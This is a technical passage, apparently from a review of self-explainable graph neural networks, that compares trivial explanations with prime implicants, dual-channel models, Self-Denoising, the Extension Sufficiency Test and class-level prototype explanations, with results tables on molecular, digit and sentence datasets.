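Even if every leak were closed, the selected subgraph would not fully explain the prediction, because the extractor processes the whole graph. A change outside the subgraph can make the extractor choose a different one, which can change the label. The classifier's input fully determines its output, but the explanation leaves out why the extractor chose that input.

Perfect faithfulness isn't always a useful goal. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if an ordinary graph classifier loses no information in its layers or readout, any change to the graph changes the output at least slightly, whatever the trained weights are. The only strictly faithful explanation is then the whole graph. Networks that select a subgraph first can avoid this result because they can discard part of the graph completely.

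### The smallest subgraph with the same label

In the paper that introduced SMGNN, Azzolin and colleagues also work out which selections the penalties favor. They assume that the network labels every graph correctly, that the classifier would also label any whole graph correctly, and that every edge is either fully selected or not selected at all. The cross-entropy is then at its minimum, and both losses are lowest when the selection is as small as possible. They call such a selection a trivial explanation, meaning a subgraph $R$ of $G$ with $f(R) = f(G)$, where no smaller subgraph has the same label.

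They compare this with a stricter notion from logic. A prime implicant explanation is a subgraph $R$ that fixes the label whatever else from $G$ is added to it:

$$f(R') = f(G) \quad \text{for every } R' \text{ with } R \subseteq R' \subseteq G,$$

and no smaller part of $R$ does the same. A trivial explanation only has to reproduce the label by itself.

The table compares the two notions on the three-node path, counting only subgraphs with at least one node. In the third row, the path lacks the edge between nodes 2 and 3, so node 3 is isolated.

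| Rule for the label | Label | Trivial explanations | Prime implicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph has an edge | Yes | Either edge | Either edge |
| No node is isolated | Yes | Either edge | Both edges together |
| No node is isolated (edge 2–3 deleted) | No | Any single node | Node 3 |
| The graph has a triangle | No | Any single node | Any single node |

In the first row, finding an edge is enough to determine the label, because adding more of the graph can't remove that edge. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the same holds for every positive label that depends only on the existence of some pattern, such as "contains a nitro group". For these labels, every trivial explanation is also a prime implicant. This is the best theoretical argument for self-explainable networks, since many chemical rules have this form.

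The second row needs both edges because, if only the edge between nodes 1 and 2 were fixed, adding node 3 without its edge would change the label. But a single edge has no isolated node, so it is a trivial explanation, just as it is for the rule "the graph has an edge". The two rules have the same trivial explanations on every graph where their labels agree, so a user could not tell from these explanations which rule a network had learned.

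In the third row, the prime implicant identifies node 3, the node a person would choose. Node 1 is an equally good trivial explanation, because any node by itself is isolated.

### When the class is the absence of a motif

The last row of the table is the most important for molecules. If a molecule is labelled "no nitro group", none of its fragments contains a nitro group either, so any single atom reproduces the label. A penalty on size will therefore favour an arbitrary atom or bond.

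Requiring the subgraph to be a prime implicant doesn't help here. Adding more of the molecule to the carbon atom can't produce a nitro group, so the atom meets this stricter definition too. It also passes the keep-only test perfectly. It fails the removal test, since deleting it doesn't change the prediction, but so does every other part of the molecule, because a subgraph can't show what is missing from the graph.

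A trained network might still classify molecules as harmless by something they contain, in which case a subgraph could be informative. But a small fragment selected in a "non-mutagenic" molecule is poor evidence that the network does so. If the network instead relies on the absence of certain structures, it makes more sense to study the subgraphs it selects in mutagenic molecules.

A trivial explanation can fail the removal test even when the label is based on presence, as each nitro group did in the molecule with two. Prime implicants can also fail this test. They can be large, and finding them may require checking every subgraph.

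### A second channel for simple rules

Some rules are hard to express as a subgraph. Suppose the label is whether a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones. In a graph with five red nodes and three blue, one red node is a trivial explanation, while a prime implicant needs three red nodes, enough to match all the blue ones. A reader can't learn from either subgraph that the network compares two counts.

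Azzolin and colleagues' remedy is a dual-channel network. One channel is an ordinary self-explainable network, such as GSAT or SMGNN. The other adds up the features $x_i$ of all nodes and applies a linear model:

$$g_2(G) = \sigma\Big(W \sum_i x_i\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. For the coloured nodes, a positive weight for red and an equal negative weight for blue would express the rule directly. A small network then combines the two channels, and its training encourages it to ignore a channel it doesn't need.

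On three synthetic tasks, the dual-channel version of GSAT chose the expected channels. Switching off each channel in turn confirmed the choice:

| What determines the label | Channels used | Accuracy without subgraph channel | Accuracy without rule channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which colour is more common | Rule | 100% | 50% |
| A cycle and at least two red nodes | Both | 50% | 60% |
| A planted motif | Subgraph | 34% | 93% |

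The division also helped on some unfamiliar graphs. For the task with a cycle and red nodes, it raised SMGNN's accuracy from 55% to 93% on one shifted test set and from 75% to 98% on another. For planted motifs, accuracy rose from 65% to 82% on one shifted set but fell from 62% to 43% on the other.

On five real datasets, adding the rule channel changed accuracy by at most two percentage points. On Graph-SST2, the dual-channel versions of both GSAT and SMGNN used only the rule channel, and accuracy rose from 86% to 87%. Summing the word features was enough, so the grammatical edges added nothing measurable. A connected subgraph of words would be a misleading explanation for such a model. On AIDS, another molecular dataset, a rule based on the number of nodes can classify every graph correctly.

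### Selecting again from the selection

Running the extractor again on a subgraph it selected often gives different edges, although it should select the same ones if the subgraph contains everything the network needs. Tai and colleagues call this self-inconsistency and trace it to the messages between nodes. The extractor computes edge scores from node features, which depend on neighbouring nodes, so masking one edge changes the features that determine the scores of others. On the three-node path, halving the weight of the edge between nodes 2 and 3 lowers node 2's first-layer value from 1.15 to 0.95. This can change the score of the edge between nodes 1 and 2, which also depends on node 2.

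On BA-2motif, most of the scores that changed belonged to edges outside the motif. Tai and colleagues suggest that training gives some edges a stable signal to keep or discard them, while the scores of the remaining edges depend on their surroundings. The penalty limits how many edges can have high scores. As it grows, edges outside the motif lose their high scores first, and eventually the motif's edges become unstable.

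They tested this with SMGNN by measuring the correlation between how much each edge's score changed and how much its neighbours' scores changed. Under a weak penalty, the correlation was stronger for edges outside the motif than for motif edges. As the penalty increased, the correlation for motif edges grew, and at $\beta = 1$ it could be stronger than for the other edges. Accuracy fell from about 95–97% under weaker penalties to 93% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 81% at $\beta = 1$. These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from one network on one synthetic dataset, and a correlation can't establish that the stable signals exist.

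The proposed correction, Self-Denoising, runs the network a second time and lowers the scores of unstable edges:

$$\tilde p_e = \max\Big(0,\; \big(1 - \eta\,|p_e^{(1)} - p_e^{(2)}|\big)\,p_e^{(1)}\Big).$$

The superscripts mark the first and second runs, and $\eta$ controls the strength of the correction. Suppose one edge scores 0.9 and then 0.3, while another scores 0.8 both times. With $\eta = 1$, the first edge's score drops to 0.36 and the second's stays at 0.8, so the second edge now ranks higher.

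Tai and colleagues applied the correction to four kinds of network on four datasets. It improved the match with annotated edges in all 16 cases and added only 4–6% to the computation. An earlier remedy, averaging the explanations of five separately trained networks, adds about 400%. The largest gain in AUC was from 0.835 to 0.874, but many gains were tiny, such as 0.990 to 0.991 for GSAT on Mutagenicity. AUC against annotations measures plausibility. The keep-only results were mixed. For example, the effect of keeping only the explanation rose from 0.4% to 1.2% for a graph attention network on Mutagenicity.

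### Subgraphs that encode the label

The analysis of trivial explanations assumed that the classifier labels any whole graph correctly. In practice the extractor and classifier train together, and they can instead learn a code in which the selected subgraph signals the label. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (2026) illustrates this with the task of comparing the numbers of red and blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, both irrelevant to the label. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the green node if there are at least as many red as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn which label each of these two colours stands for.

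This network classifies every graph correctly but always gives an irrelevant explanation. The green node can't have determined the label, since it appears in every graph. The extractor determined the label from the red and blue nodes, which the explanation omits. The paper proves that such a solution can achieve the lowest possible loss for GSAT, SMGNN and three other designs, provided that every edge or node is either fully selected or not selected at all. The penalty can even favor this solution, because a single node that encodes the label is smaller than a selection of the nodes that determine it.

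The usual tests can miss the problem. Take the graph with five red and three blue nodes again:

1. The extractor selects the green node, and the classifier returns "at least as many red".
2. In the keep-only test, the network receives the green node alone. There are now zero red and zero blue nodes, which counts as a tie, so the extractor selects green again and the label stays the same.
3. Tests that delete only edges change nothing, because the extractor counts nodes.
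4. If the network receives the green, violet and three blue nodes, the extractor switches to violet and the label changes.

The selection is also perfectly self-consistent, so Self-Denoising would not lower the green node's score. A removal test is also unsuitable, because the classifier depends on the code.

The paper's own test, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), looks for cases like step 4. It adds different parts of the original graph to the explanation and records the largest change in the prediction:

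$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big),$$

where $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. A value of zero means that the label never changes, which is the main condition for a prime implicant. Checking every $G'$ is infeasible, so the experiments sampled 50 for each explanation.

The paper compared the tests on networks whose explanations were known to be unrelated to their predictions. EST rejected between 48% and 100% of these explanations, depending on the network and dataset. The ordinary keep-only test rejected as few as 8%, and its robust version as few as 0%.

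Similar explanations also appeared after ordinary training with settings that favoured small selections, as the examples in the table show. The digits are handwritten numerals converted into graphs of image patches, and the sentences come from a version of Graph-SST2 in which every graph contains a comma and a full stop. DIR is a network that selects a fixed share of each graph.

| Network and task | Accuracy | Typical selection | Rejected by EST | Rejected by keep-only test |
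|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, colours | 99% | Green or violet node | 87% | 54% |
| SMGNN, digits | 87% | Background | 99.5% | 69% |
| GSAT, digits | 95% | The digit | 2% | 1% |
| DIR, sentences | 83% | Punctuation and common function words | 50% | 38% |
| SMGNN, sentences | 83% | Emotional words | 4% | 2% |
| GSAT, sentences | 84% | The whole sentence | 0% | 0% |

SMGNN selected the background for digits but sensible words for sentences, so a network's design doesn't determine whether its explanations can be trusted. GSAT's perfect score on sentences doesn't show that its explanations are good, because EST can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation. EST may also reject a faithful explanation because one of the sampled graphs is unlike the training data. The paper presents these false alarms as acceptable because the test catches more misleading explanations.

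### Explanations for a whole class

Some self-explainable networks also learn patterns meant to characterise a class. ProtGNN and a later network, PGIB, learn several prototypes per class, but their original evaluations covered only explanations of single predictions. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested the prototypes as explanations of whole classes and compared them with their own network, GraphOracle.

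GraphOracle first collects candidate subgraphs by random walks from well-connected nodes. A graph network turns every graph and candidate into a vector $z$, and the similarity between graph $G$ and candidate $S_j$ is

$$\psi_j = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_G - z_{S_j}\rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\right),$$

where $\theta$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Fully connected layers then predict the class from these similarities alone. A further term in the training objective encourages each candidate to favour one class.

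The test ranks the candidates or prototypes by how differently they affect the classes, then masks their similarities instead of deleting parts of the graph. The table shows the effect of removing the top-ranked half minus the effect of keeping only that half, in percentage points, so higher is better.

| Network | MUTAG | Mutagenicity | BA-2motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphOracle | 32.7 | 20.9 | 26.5 |
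| ProtGNN | 0.5 | −0.1 | −4.6 |
| PGIB | −21.9 | −10.2 | −1.3 |

ProtGNN and PGIB clearly fail this test, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the two models' prototypes are not faithful explanations of a class. But the comparison favors GraphOracle, because its predictions depend entirely on the similarities. PGIB's classifier also receives features of the individual graph directly, so it keeps much of its information when prototypes are masked. On BA-2motif, PGIB classified only 54% of the test graphs correctly, so it had barely learned the classes and could not have good explanations of them.

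GraphOracle ran at least twice as fast as the other class-level methods. Its top pattern for mutagenic molecules in MUTAG was the nitro group. GraphOracle classified 91% of the MUTAG test molecules correctly, but that test set has only about 20 molecules. On the larger Mutagenicity dataset, its accuracy was 76%, compared with 80% for ProtGNN and 82% for an ordinary GIN.

GraphOracle's explanations also have weaknesses. A graph's vector can be similar to a candidate subgraph's even if the graph doesn't contain that subgraph. In addition, the ranking comes from the last layer's weights, but in most of the experiments an earlier layer had already mixed the similarities, so a large weight may not correspond to any single subgraph.
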